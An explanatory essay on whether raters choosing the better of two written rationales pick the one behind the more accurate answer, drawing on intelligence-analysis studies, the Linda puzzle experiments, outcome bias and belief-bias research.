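# Choosing the better of two rationales: do raters' preferences track correct answers?

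## What is being measured when a rater picks the better of two rationales?

A rationale is a written justification for an answer, a forecast or a recommendation. One way to measure how good rationales are is to compare them in pairs. A rater (usually a person, sometimes a computer program) reads two rationales for answers to the same problem and picks the one that justifies its answer better. In the strict version, forced choice, the rater can't declare a tie. Psychologists who study perception have long used forced choice, for instance by showing people two items and asking which is brighter. *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022) describes how forced choice has more recently spread to written argument.

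Several fields now use the method. In intelligence analysis, the United States government's CREATE programme aimed to help groups of analysts write better-reasoned reports. As part of that programme, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, tested forced choice on problems with known answers. Teachers and examiners call the method comparative judgement. Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut, in *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*, applied it to young learners' writing in English. As they describe it, many judges each compare a series of paired performances, and their decisions produce a rank order and a set of scores. Researchers on argument collect forced choices between short debate texts and often turn them into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula related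 to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work of the 1920s. In AI evaluation, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had twelve large language models act as raters and compared the models' choices with people's.

### A puzzle and two rationales

Peter is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Henry. Peter is married and Henry is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".

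The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is, she is looking at Henry, who is unmarried. If she is not, Peter, who is married, is looking at her.

Most people miss this. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier reported giving the puzzle, with different names, to 215 people online. Of these, 166 answered that it was impossible to tell, because the puzzle doesn't say whether Linda is married. Of those 166, 35% chose the highest point on the confidence scale.

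Here are two rationales, written for illustration. One is plain and correct:

> Yes. If Linda is married, she's looking at Henry, who isn't. If she's not married, Peter, who is married, is looking at her.

The other is polished and wrong:

> We cannot tell. Peter is married and Henry is not, but both glances depend on Linda, and we don't know whether she is married. A disciplined reasoner does not guess at missing facts, so the question has no determinate answer.

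A rater sees the puzzle first and then the two texts side by side, without an answer key. Marcoci and colleagues told their raters to "decide which team you think justified their answer best" and to click on that team's rationale. Raters give no scores or explanations, so researchers base any conclusions about the quality of the rationales on tallies of these clicks.

### Good reasons and right answers can come apart

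In the pair above, the better reasons go with the right answer. They need not. Reasons can be good or bad and an answer can be right or wrong, which makes four combinations, and Trouche and colleagues came across all of them with this one puzzle. The examples here use the names Peter, Linda and Henry:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | "If Linda is married she is looking at Henry; if not, Peter is looking at her." | "Married" and "not married" may not cover everyone: Linda could be widowed or in a civil union. |
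| Bad reasons | "Because Henry isn't married and Linda is looking at him." | "It doesn't say whether Linda is married." |

People can get the right answer by luck. Of the 28 people who answered "yes" in the online experiment, nine could not justify it. One wrote that Linda is looking at Henry, who is unmarried. That doesn't settle the question unless we know whether Linda is married, so this person chose the right option without solving the puzzle. Someone guessing at random among the three options would be right a third of the time.

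Careful reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues later had students discuss the puzzle in small groups, and one group declined to answer "yes", arguing that the two categories do not cover every marital status. A widow could be counted as simply not married, but the students had understood how the proof works and found a real question about its wording, and the researchers judged their justification defensible. Trouche and colleagues also point out that people throughout history have defended wrong physical theories for very good reasons, because they lacked concepts that nobody had yet worked out.

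Outside puzzles, when the quality of someone's reasoning doesn't match the result, the reason is usually chance. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with chest pain and a heart operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of patients. His physician decides to operate. In one version the man recovers, and in the other he dies. The physician had the same information and weighed the same odds in both, so the quality of the reasoning was the same. Yet the twenty students who read these cases rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

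Twenty students is a small sample, but the effect has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, and found gaps of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between success and failure. Even the participants who said that outcomes ought not to count showed a gap of 0.64. This is a good reason to keep the correct answer from raters, as Marcoci and colleagues did: a rater who knows it will probably judge the reasoning by it. (With a puzzle the precaution is only partial, since the rater may work out the answer alone.)

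Outcomes can still be evidence about thinking. Baron and Hershey allow that when we know little about what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision. They criticize people who let the result sway them even when they already have all the relevant information.

### What the click might be tracking

Four properties are easy to run together here, and a rater's choice could in principle reflect any of them.

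Accuracy is how close the answer alone, without its rationale, is to the known solution or to what happened. It can be all or nothing, as in the Linda problem, or a matter of degree, as when people estimate the number of sweets in a jar.

Quality of reasoning is how well the stated reasons support the answer. Soundness also requires the premises to be true. Suppose someone misreads the puzzle and believes that Linda is married. "Yes" follows from that belief and is the right answer, but the rationale is unsound because it rests on a premise that isn't given in the puzzle. When every step is a deduction, a sound rationale cannot have a false conclusion. Most reasoning about the world gives weaker support, so true premises and a sensible inference can still lead to a wrong forecast.

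Persuasiveness is a rationale's power to make readers accept its conclusion, whether or not they should. A sound rationale can fail to persuade. Trouche and colleagues showed a correct argument by cases to the 166 people who had answered that it was impossible to tell, and 101 of them did not change their minds.

It, or at least its trappings, can also be present where soundness is missing. In one of the problems that Marcoci and colleagues used, a person drawn at random from two groups of 100 says that he has no flying licence. Twenty per cent of group A have a licence, and 60% of group B. The task is to work out how likely he is to belong to group A. One team counted the people without a licence. There are 80 in group A and 40 in group B, so the chance is 80 in 120, or 67%. Another team stated Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence), defined its symbols,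 put in numbers and arrived at 25%. The notation looks expert and the arithmetic is correct, but 25% is the chance for a person who *does* have a licence.

### Three dimensions of argument quality

Researchers who study argument divide quality more finely. The taxonomy they use most comes from *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), which combines earlier theories into fifteen dimensions under logical, rhetorical and dialectical headings. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) puts the finer distinctions into everyday language. These distinctions are easiest to understand when applied to the "cannot tell" rationale.

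Logical quality, or cogency, concerns whether the argument, taken by itself, gives reasons that are believable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to establish it. The polished rationale meets the first two criteria, because we haven't been told Linda's status and her status is relevant. It fails the third because both possible cases give the same answer, so we can answer without knowing which one holds.

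Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is how well an argument persuades its audience. It covers the author's apparent trustworthiness and knowledge, the emotions the text stirs, the clarity of the language, the fit between style and subject, and the order of the parts. The polished rationale has some advantages over the plain one here. Its line about the disciplined reasoner makes its author sound trustworthy, though it adds nothing to the case for "cannot tell".

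An argument has dialectical quality, or reasonableness, if the audience can accept how it treats the issue, if it helps to settle the disagreement, and if it deals with the objections that others may raise. The polished rationale never addresses the objection that matters, which is that one could try out both possibilities for Linda. The plain rationale consists almost entirely of trying them out.

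*Rhetoric, Dialectic, and Logic as Related to Argument* (2012) proposes that rhetoric is the theory of arguments in speeches, dialectic the theory of arguments in conversations, and logic the theory of good reasoning in both. It disputes the idea that the three are perspectives on the same argument. If this is right, how well somebody reasoned is a question of logic wherever the reasoning appears, and style should not affect the judgment.

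A forced choice reduces all of these dimensions to a single bit, as Marcoci and colleagues acknowledge. One rater may prefer the plain rationale for its proof while another prefers the polished one for its clarity and tone, and each may be right about the dimension they had in mind. Telling raters to pick the best-justified answer presumably leads them to give more weight to logic, but their choices don't show whether they did.

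### Testing the method where the answers are known

Raters' choices cannot be tested by comparing them with the true quality of each rationale. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 collections of rated arguments. They argue that judgements of argument quality are unavoidably subjective, that several of them may be valid at once, and that there is no unequivocal truth to compare them with.

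Psychologists who build tests deal with this kind of difficulty indirectly. They check whether a measure is related to something else that it ought to be related to, called the criterion. If it is, the measure has criterion validity. In the usual procedure, described by Cronbach and Meehl (1955), an investigator who wants to predict a criterion gives people a test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. For choices between rationales, the criterion is the accuracy of the answers. Here the researchers don't need raters to predict the criterion, because they have already solved the puzzles. They use accuracy as a stand-in for quality of reasoning, which no one can observe directly.

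The simplest statistic is choice accuracy, the share of pairs in which the rater picks the rationale behind the more accurate answer. Guessing gives 50% on average. Suppose ten people write rationales for the Linda puzzle, four answering "yes" and six "cannot tell". Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 have two right answers or two wrong ones. These tied pairs are excluded because choice accuracy is undefined for them. That leaves 4 × 6 = 24 pairs with one right and one wrong answer. A rater who picks the rationale for the right answer in 16 of them has a choice accuracy of 67%.

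Whether a rationale ends in the correct answer is an imperfect stand-in for the quality of its reasoning. A rater with perfect judgement of reasoning might well prefer the students' argument about widows to a lucky "yes" from somebody who never thought about Linda's status, and the scoring would count that as a mistake. Such a rater could therefore fall short of 100%, by an amount that depends on how many lucky and unlucky rationales are in the set. A rater can also score well without judging reasons at all, by solving the puzzle and choosing whichever text ends in the right answer. Trouche and colleagues dealt with part of the problem in their own experiments by counting a "yes" as correct only if it came with a correct justification.

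People most want to use this method on questions without known answers, such as what a foreign government intends. Nobody can count how often raters choose the better analyst's report on such a question, so researchers test raters on puzzles with known answers and apply the results to questions without them. Marcoci and colleagues do this explicitly in their 2022 paper, where they write that raters could reliably use the method on topics with no correct solution. Results from the puzzles alone cannot confirm this. Most of the puzzles include all the information needed to solve them, so a rater in doubt can check a rationale line by line against the problem, whereas a reader of an analyst's report often has little to check it against.

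## Why should a better-justified answer be more likely to be correct?

Accuracy can stand in for quality of reasoning only if good reasons lead to right answers more often than bad reasons do. In *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, the psychologist Ulrike Hahn (2020) claims that anyone who argues already assumes something like this. Hahn reasons that because people can make up an argument for any position, arguing could never reliably lead anyone to the truth if all arguments were equally good. People who argue to find something out must therefore assume that some arguments are better than others, and that the better ones have some connection with truth.

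This shows what arguers assume, and they could be wrong. Hahn also warns against calling an argument strong just because people find it strong. The fact that an argument convinces people doesn't show that it should, just as the fact that people litter doesn't show that they should.

Hahn's own measure of strength comes from probability theory. Take a claim C and a piece of evidence e that somebody offers for it. The evidence is diagnostic to the extent that it is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false, and the measure is the ratio of the two probabilities:

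P(e | C) / P(e | not C)

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after hearing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

One of Hahn's examples is the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The strength of this argument depends on how the drug has been tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all new drugs are safe, and that a clinical trial is clean for every safe drug and for one in five unsafe drugs. A clean trial then has a ratio of 1 to 0.2, or 5, so it raises the odds that the drug is safe from 1:1 to 5:1, a probability of 83%. A second, independent clean trial raises the odds to 25:1, or 96%. But if nobody has run a trial, nobody will have found side effects whether the drug is safe or dangerous, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:1.

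The link with accuracy follows from the arithmetic. Suppose two people read about one clean trial of a drug, and one concludes that the drug is safe and the other that it is dangerous. Over many drugs, the first person will be right five times in six. Hahn cites a more general result about the Brier score, which measures the error of a stated probability by squaring its distance from what happened. People who keep their probabilities consistent and revise them by Bayes' rule minimise this error across all the ways they can conceive of the world turning out. Good reasoning therefore improves accuracy, but it has to start from premises, and neither logic nor probability theory can establish whether those are true.

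### When the link ought to hold

Applying this to pairs of rationales assumes, among other things, that both writers have the same evidence and that it is enough to settle the question. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, asked visitors to a science festival how many lifts there are in the Empire State Building. There are 73. One person might reason carefully from the number of floors and office workers to an answer of 40, while another writes only, "73, the guide told us when I went." Such testimony can be excellent evidence, but a reader who can't check it will probably still prefer the careful estimate.

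The Linda puzzle avoids this difficulty because everything one needs to solve it is in the question. Trouche and colleagues worked with puzzles of this kind, which psychologists call intellective tasks. Such a task has a right answer, and somebody who has it can prove it in words or mathematics that everyone shares. Trouche and colleagues take two conditions on the people involved from the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis. Those who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and whoever has the solution must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Someone who writes a rationale gets only one attempt to demonstrate the solution, since the reader can't ask questions.

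### Reading an argument against one's own answer

Trouche and colleagues tested whether people recognise a good argument when these conditions hold, by showing them arguments that contradicted the answer they had just given. In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. The best known asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05. After each problem, the students read a justification written by an earlier participant. The researchers picked it at random from four, two for the right answer and two for the tempting one. The four were roughly equal in length and complexity, and none contained phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess".

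Students switched answers in 18 of the 40 cases (45%) where they had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, but in none of the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

Online participants given the Linda puzzle also switched only from the wrong answer to the right one. After reading the proof, 65 people changed from "cannot tell" to "yes", and 62 of them could then justify the new answer correctly. Another 101 stayed with "cannot tell". None of the 19 people who had already solved the puzzle switched to a wrong answer. Confidence didn't explain who switched. Among those who started with the wrong answer, 42% of the more confident half and 36% of the less confident half changed their minds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

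Part of this asymmetry is easy to explain. People who have worked out that the answer is "yes" have almost certainly already considered "cannot tell" and rejected it, so reading the argument for it is hardly a test. One of the control experiments addresses this. The researchers kept the rest of the puzzle the same but asked whether a married person is looking at another married person. The answer then depends on Linda, so "cannot tell" is correct. They showed people the same two arguments. If people had been persuaded by the wording of the proof, it should have persuaded them here too, but only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly accepted it.

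Another control comes closest to a choice between two rationales. Sixty people solved the original puzzle and then read both arguments, one for each answer. Leaving out five who had given odd justifications, five people had the right answer beforehand and kept it, and 21 of the other 50 switched to it. So 26 of 55 people, or 47%, ended up with the right answer, which is no better than chance. This doesn't quite measure how well people choose between arguments, because the researchers asked for their answers, not which argument was better, and people may keep an answer even when they can see that the other argument is better. The result is still a reason for caution. People who changed their answers in these experiments moved towards the truth, but more than half of those who read a good argument against their answer didn't change it.

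### Truth wins, mostly

Conversation has a much stronger effect. Psychologists say that "truth wins" when a group adopts the right answer as soon as one member understands it, even if that member is alone. Trouche and colleagues had students in Neuchâtel solve the Linda puzzle individually and then in groups of three to five, and the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In eleven groups somebody had solved it beforehand, and all eleven ended with the right answer. In five of them, one student had talked round companions who all agreed on the same wrong answer. (The group that argued about widows would have been an exception, but the researchers left it out of the count.)

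In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested whether learning that others disagree is enough to improve people's answers, without hearing why. They put 226 students in twelve groups. In half of the groups, students could discuss the problem with their neighbours. In the other half, they could only look at their neighbours' answers silently. Right answers spread fast through the groups that talked, in one case starting from two students out of fourteen. Looking at answers in silence produced no gain over thinking alone. In one of the talking groups, nobody had the right answer at the start or at the end.

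The festival experiment repeated the talking condition with 1,958 people, in groups of up to about 200, each working on one problem. Correct answers rose from 12% to 84% on the Linda puzzle, and from 41% to 91% on a version of the bat-and-ball problem that used a baguette and a sweet instead.

A rater comparing two pieces of text can't raise objections, but much of an argument's persuasive effect survives in writing. Claidière and colleagues passed written proofs of the Linda puzzle down chains of readers, eight generations long. Each new proof came from a reader who had started with the wrong answer and switched to the right one. The last proofs in the chain persuaded readers about as often as the first. Incomplete proofs did worse. A statement that Linda's marital status makes no difference persuaded 22% of the readers who had been wrong, while a proof that went through both cases, married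 and unmarried, persuaded 50%. Readers were responding to how well the text supported its answer, as the forced-choice method requires.

The right answer prevails less often on some problems than on others. Trouche and colleagues gave 151 French ten-year-olds three arithmetic problems. On two of these, the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups where somebody began with it, and on the third in only 8 of 13. In the third problem, a stamp collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, ten on each sale. The tempting answer is €10, because buying the stamp back for more than he sold it for looks like a loss. The children who got €20 had good reasons for it, usually plain adding and subtracting, yet they often gave way to a more confident classmate. The researchers suggest that these children could show that their own answer was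 right but couldn't explain what was wrong with the other one. Rationales that people write separately have the same weakness, since neither writer has seen the other's mistake.

In other cases, people lack the knowledge a problem requires. Stanovich and West found in 1999 that arguments for the accepted answer won over more people than arguments for the competing answer on most of the reasoning problems they tried, but not on problems about base rates (how common something is to begin with). Trouche and colleagues reply that experts argued over some of these problems for a long time, and that nobody can expect participants to discover Bayes' theorem unaided. The flying-licence problem is of the same kind, although one team avoided the theorem by counting people. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave 13-year-olds a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation,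 and discussion made their answers worse.

Questions of fact gave mixed results at the festival. After discussion, the average error fell from 55 to 48 on the number of lifts, and from 96 to 52 on the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup. For the lifts, whole groups moved towards the true figure. For the goals, the most extreme guesses moved towards the middle, but the groups' averages did not improve overall, since two moved closer to the true figure and two moved further away. Mercier and Claidière think that arguments drew people towards the truth in both cases. But people can't prove their answers to each other on questions like these, and the gains were far smaller than on the puzzles.

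### What breaks the link

Misleading evidence is the simplest case in which a better-justified answer is wrong. In the drug example, one in six of the drugs that pass a single trial is still dangerous. Someone who reads the trial carefully will misjudge those drugs, even though someone who distrusts all medicines will get them right. The careful reader would need more evidence, not better reasoning, to avoid the mistake. A rater who prefers the careful rationale loses a point. This does little harm in a study with many separate questions, because the misleading cases will be in the minority. If the study has only one question and the evidence on it is misleading, the best rationales will all be wrong.

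Lucky guesses weaken the link between justification and correctness because they pair a correct answer with bad reasoning. In the experiments of Claidière and colleagues, one participant correctly answered "yes" but argued that Linda must be single because she is looking at a single man: "Maybe she desires him." The online experiment produced 28 "yes" rationales, nine of them without a proper justification. Suppose a perfect judge of reasoning compared each one with a standard "cannot tell" rationale. The judge would choose correctly in the 19 cases with a proper justification and toss a coin in the other nine, where both rationales are bad. The judge's average accuracy would be 84%, the most anyone could expect on this set by judging the reasoning alone. Lucky guesses are less of a problem when there are no multiple-choice options, since few people reach the correct answer to the bat-and-ball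 problem, 5 cents, by accident.

A rationale may also have little to do with how its author reached the answer. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory*, reviews evidence that people facing a problem such as the bat and ball first have an intuition and then look mostly for reasons to support it, a habit psychologists call myside bias. They don't check very hard whether those reasons are good. In some studies the best reasoners, or the best-informed people, were the most biased. If the answer comes first, a good rationale may mainly reflect its author's skill at writing rationales.

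This weakens the link but doesn't remove it, because a true answer is usually easier to defend well. Nobody can produce a sound argument that the ball costs 10 cents, for example. In matters of judgement, though, a worse answer can be easier to defend. Mercier describes experiments in which people found it hard to justify choosing an electronic product with fewer features when the price was the same. They often chose the one with more features, which was more complicated to use and satisfied them less.

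### Readers who start from the conclusion

Mercier thinks that people are much better at judging others' arguments than at making their own. They set a high standard but accept strong arguments. The experiments on the Linda puzzle fit this view, though Mercier is an author of all of them. Research on belief bias suggests that people judge arguments less well than Mercier thinks. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and psychologists have mostly studied it with syllogisms, short arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises.

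By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim depend on both its prior odds and the new evidence, so a person can reasonably accept that an argument is good and still doubt its conclusion. But a rater deciding which of two answers is better justified should ignore the prior odds, whereas a rater with belief bias reports which conclusion seems more likely.

Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, looked for this bias in people choosing between two arguments. Participants saw two syllogisms, one valid and one invalid, and had to say which was valid. Trippas (2013), in *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, gives the details of experiments with this design. Here is a pair built to the same pattern, with a nonsense word in it so that nobody can have an opinion about the premises:

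| Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|
| No parrots are redes. Some birds are redes. So some birds are not parrots. | No birds are redes. Some parrots are redes. So some birds are not parrots. |

In the valid argument, the birds that are redes can't be parrots. The premises of the invalid argument show only that some parrots are not birds, which is a different claim.

At first, both arguments in a pair had the same conclusion, and both stayed on the screen. Twenty students picked the valid one 69% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 71% of the time when it was absurd, such as "some parrots are not birds". In the next experiment, the conclusions could differ, so students could just choose the believable one. Students who did that would have scored well when the valid argument had the believable conclusion and badly when it had the absurd one. The thirty students in the analysis scored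 67% in both cases.

This was surprising because researchers had been finding belief bias in single arguments for decades. Trippas suggests that people normally read the conclusion first and work back to the premises, but that when two arguments are side by side, they compare the premises instead, which makes the difference in structure stand out. To test this, the researchers kept both conclusions visible but showed an argument's premises only when the student clicked on it, and hid the other argument's premises. This time belief affected accuracy, and the 52 students scored 77% when both conclusions were absurd and 72% when both were believable.

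When the conclusions differed, the students scored 77% if the valid argument had the believable conclusion and 73% if the invalid one did. That gap could easily be chance, so they had not simply started to favour what they believed. They had become better at reasoning about conclusions they disbelieved, perhaps because they looked harder for a flaw. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes a similar pattern for single arguments, where validity affects people's verdicts more when the conclusion is unbelievable.

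The five-point gap among 52 students was only just statistically significant, but Trippas and colleagues found the effect again in two further experiments, where it depended on participants' cognitive ability and thinking style. The earlier groups were small enough that a modest bias could have gone undetected. The comparison between the two displays is probably the useful part for raters of rationales. Two short texts about Linda fit side by side on a screen, but people can't take in two long reports at once, so readers of long reports are more like the students who had to click.

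### Choosing an answer or choosing its reasons

When two rationales end in different answers, a rater who can solve the problem can choose between them without judging the reasoning. Suppose a share *s* of raters solve it and pick the rationale that matches their answer, while the rest guess. Choice accuracy is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Raters can therefore reach 70% accuracy without judging the reasoning if 40% of them solve the problem.

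When a wrong answer is tempting, the same habit lowers the score. If all raters pick the rationale that agrees with their own answer, choice accuracy equals the share of them who have the right one. On the Linda puzzle, only 14% of the people online who answered either "yes" or "cannot tell" gave the correct answer, "yes". So it helps to know how raters do on the problem without the rationales. If they choose the right rationale much more often than they find the right answer, they are probably using something in the text. That is unlikely to be the bare answer, since seeing other people's answers didn't help the silent groups. Even then, they may not have followed the reasoning. In one experiment by Claidière and colleagues, 59 people switched to "yes" after reading a complete proof, but 20 of them couldn't give a complete proof themselves.

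The syllogisms suggest a cleaner design for testing raters on the Linda puzzle. When both arguments end in the same conclusion, knowing the answer doesn't help raters choose, so a score reliably above 50% must come from something else in the texts. Students scored between 67% and 77% on such pairs. A researcher could likewise pair the Linda proof with a lucky "yes" of similar length and polish, since length and polish can also sway raters. Raters who look only at answers would score 50%. The researcher could then add pairs in which the better reasoning ends in the wrong answer, such as the students' argument about widows beside a lucky "yes". On those pairs, raters who go by answers would choose differently from raters who go by reasons.

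Two rationales that give the same answer are tied on correctness, so the researcher needs another standard for deciding which reasoning is better. For syllogisms, the researcher can use the rules of logic. For analysts' reports, the researcher would have to ask experts which report is better reasoned, but the method was supposed to test that kind of judgement.

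## How often do raters pick the rationale behind the more accurate answer?

Marcoci and colleagues had raters choose between two rationales whose answers differed in accuracy. Untrained raters picked the rationale behind the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time, and experts in logic and reasoning did so 74.4% of the time. Both groups clearly did better than guessing. The percentages may not hold for other collections of texts, because they depend a good deal on which problems were included and how the researchers counted the choices.

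### Where the rationales came from

The experiment was part of CREATE, the American programme on intelligence analysts' reasoning. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the programme. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* describes CREATE's products as online platforms where scattered teams can assess evidence together and challenge each other's assumptions. IARPA called for proposals in 2016 and chose four research groups, according to the University of Melbourne's *The SWARM Platform*. One was Melbourne's SWARM project, which ran this experiment. People who build such a platform need a way to tell whether the reports written on it are better reasoned. The programme therefore began with what *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* calls constrained problems, which have a known solution and contain all the information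 needed to reach it.

In early 2019 the SWARM researchers invited 4,179 people from their research pool, and 233 agreed to take part. They formed 18 teams: four of 5 people, six of 10, four of 15 and four of 21. Each team had 48 hours to work on 19 problems and submitted one answer and one rationale for each problem it completed. In half of the teams, members used a simple version of the Delphi method, a procedure for structuring group judgement. They worked alone for the first 24 hours, then saw each other's attempts and looked for a consensus. The other teams could talk from the start. Marcoci and colleagues had preregistered a hypothesis about which procedure would give more accurate answers, but they pooled all the rationales and left the result out of the article because it has no bearing on whether forced choice is valid.

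That gave them 279 rationales, which averaged 162 words and ranged from three to 856. Two of the 19 problems turned out to repeat others, leaving 17 distinct problems, but the 279 rationales still include 22 for the repeats.

Some of the problems came from business and law school admissions tests. One was a Raven's matrix, an intelligence-test item in which the solver finds the missing figure in a pattern. The researchers made up others. Teams had to work out where and when somebody took a photograph, identify an object, find the source of a text, predict the next move in a real game of checkers, and estimate the number of sweets in a jar. Two more were probability problems, including the flying-licence problem.

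### Who judged them, and which pairs counted

The novices were 218 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they earned 10 US dollars an hour. Each read a problem and then judged pairs of rationales for it, about 26 pairs on average. Three novices judged each of 1,915 pairs, for a total of roughly 5,700 choices.

The six experts were five postdoctoral researchers and an advanced PhD student. All had studied logic or the psychology of reasoning at postgraduate level, taught logic and marked students' work. They earned about 40 Australian dollars an hour. They judged rationales for nine of the problems, which the study's researchers picked partly to suit the experts' training. Two experts judged each of 1,162 pairs, so each expert made nearly 390 choices. Neither group knew how accurate an answer was or how large a team had written it.

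Many pairs were tied, and the researchers excluded them when they calculated choice accuracy. This can remove most of a problem's pairs. On the matrix problem, 94% of answers were right, meaning 15 of the 16 rationales had the right answer and one had a wrong answer. Of the 120 possible pairs, 105 set one right answer against another and were excluded. The remaining 15 pairs all contain the same wrong rationale.

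On some problems, such as estimating the number of sweets, an answer could be partly right. Two estimates are rarely equally accurate, so these problems produced few ties and contributed far more pairs to the overall result than the other problems.

### Experts against novices

The gap between the novices' 62.2% and the experts' 74.4% overstates the experts' advantage, because the novices also judged eight problems that the experts never saw. Marcoci and colleagues compared the groups more fairly by using only the rationales that both had judged, with two choices per pair from each group. There, the experts chose the rationale behind the more accurate answer 76% of the time and the novices 66%, a gap of about ten percentage points instead of twelve.

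The researchers had expected the experts to do better, and they count the result as evidence for the method, because people who know about reasoning should be better at forced choice if it measures quality of reasoning. The experts were ahead on seven of the nine problems. Oddly, their largest lead was on identifying an object, which has little to do with logic. They scored 90% on that problem and the novices 65%. On the problem that tested logical principles, the experts led by 12 points.

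Training in logic may therefore be only part of the explanation. The experts also earned more, took longer over each choice and judged about fifteen times as many pairs per person. A few conscientious novices working on the same terms might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment had no such group.

Some raters may also have solved the problem themselves and looked for the rationale that gave their own answer. If 24% of the novices' choices came from people who knew the answer and the rest were guesses, they would be expected to reach their 62.2%. The experts would need 49% to reach their 74.4%, which is plausible because they teach logic and most teams solved these problems. The raters only clicked on rationales, so we don't know what they would have answered.

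### What separates the easy problems from the hard ones

Results for individual problems varied very widely around these averages. The table gives Marcoci and colleagues' results for each problem, ordered by the novices' choice accuracy. "Graded" means that an answer could be more or less accurate, rather than simply right or wrong.

| Problem | Scoring | Teams' average score | Novices' choice accuracy | Experts' choice accuracy |
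|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrix | Right or wrong | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Critical reasoning 1 | Right or wrong | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Syllogisms | Right or wrong | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| Conclusions from data | Right or wrong | 74% | 74% | 86% |
| Source of a text | Right or wrong | 17% | 74% | – |
| Photograph 3 | Graded | 57% | 74% | – |
| Reading comprehension 1 | Right or wrong | 75% | 69% | 87% |
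| Photograph 2 | Graded | 43% | 68% | – |
| Identifying an object | Right or wrong | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Photograph 1 | Graded | 62% | 60% | 65% |
| Logical principles | Right or wrong | 61% | 60% | 72% |
| Complex probability | Graded | 51% | 55% | – |
| Flying licence | Graded | 7% | 52% | 44% |
| Checkers | Graded | 67% | 52% | – |
| Reading comprehension 2 | Right or wrong | 79% | 52% | – |
| Sweets in a jar | Graded | 23% | 51% | – |
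| Critical reasoning 2 | Right or wrong | 86% | 36% | – |

The novices' choice accuracy was only weakly related to how easy a problem was to solve. Across the 17 problems, its correlation with the teams' average score was about 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The novices did well on the problem of finding the source of the text, which few teams solved, and worse than chance on the second critical-reasoning problem, which most teams solved.

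The type of scoring made a difference, with novices averaging 69% on the ten problems with right-or-wrong answers and 59% on the seven graded ones. When both answers are wrong and one is slightly less wrong, there is little reason to expect its rationale to be better.

The flying-licence problem is the clearest case. An average of 7% means that about one team in fifteen was right, so only 14 of the 105 pairs contain the right answer. The published margins of error imply that nearly all 105 pairs counted, so most comparisons were between two wrong answers. For example, a rater might compare a team that got 25% from Bayes' theorem with one that answered 50% because there are two groups. The true figure is 67%, so 50% counts as the more accurate answer, even though the team that tried to use the evidence arguably reasoned better. A rater who prefers that team's rationale is marked wrong. The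 experts' 44% may well come from choices like this, in which case it is a poor measure of how well they judge reasoning.

Marcoci and colleagues also suspect that the experts found it hard to tell better rationales from worse ones because so few answers were right. But a shortage of right answers can't explain the difficulty alone, since only 17% of answers about the source of the text were right, and novices still picked the rationale behind the more accurate answer 74% of the time. Those answers were either right or wrong, so every scored pair contained a right one.

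Raters also seem to do better when they can check the answer. The photograph problems were graded too, but novices scored between 60% and 74% on them. In the 2022 conference paper, Marcoci and colleagues explain that recognising São Paulo takes some knowledge of Brazilian architecture, or even of the city's phone booths and streetlights, but anyone who recognises it can convince the rest of the team by sending a link to a street-level picture. A rater can presumably be convinced in the same way. Nobody can count the sweets in a photograph of a jar, and a real checkers player doesn't always make the move that good reasoning recommends. The novices were practically guessing on both of those problems.

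The second reading-comprehension problem and the second critical-reasoning problem don't fit this explanation. Both came from the business-school test, and a careful rater could have checked the rationales against the question, but the novices scored 52% and 36%.

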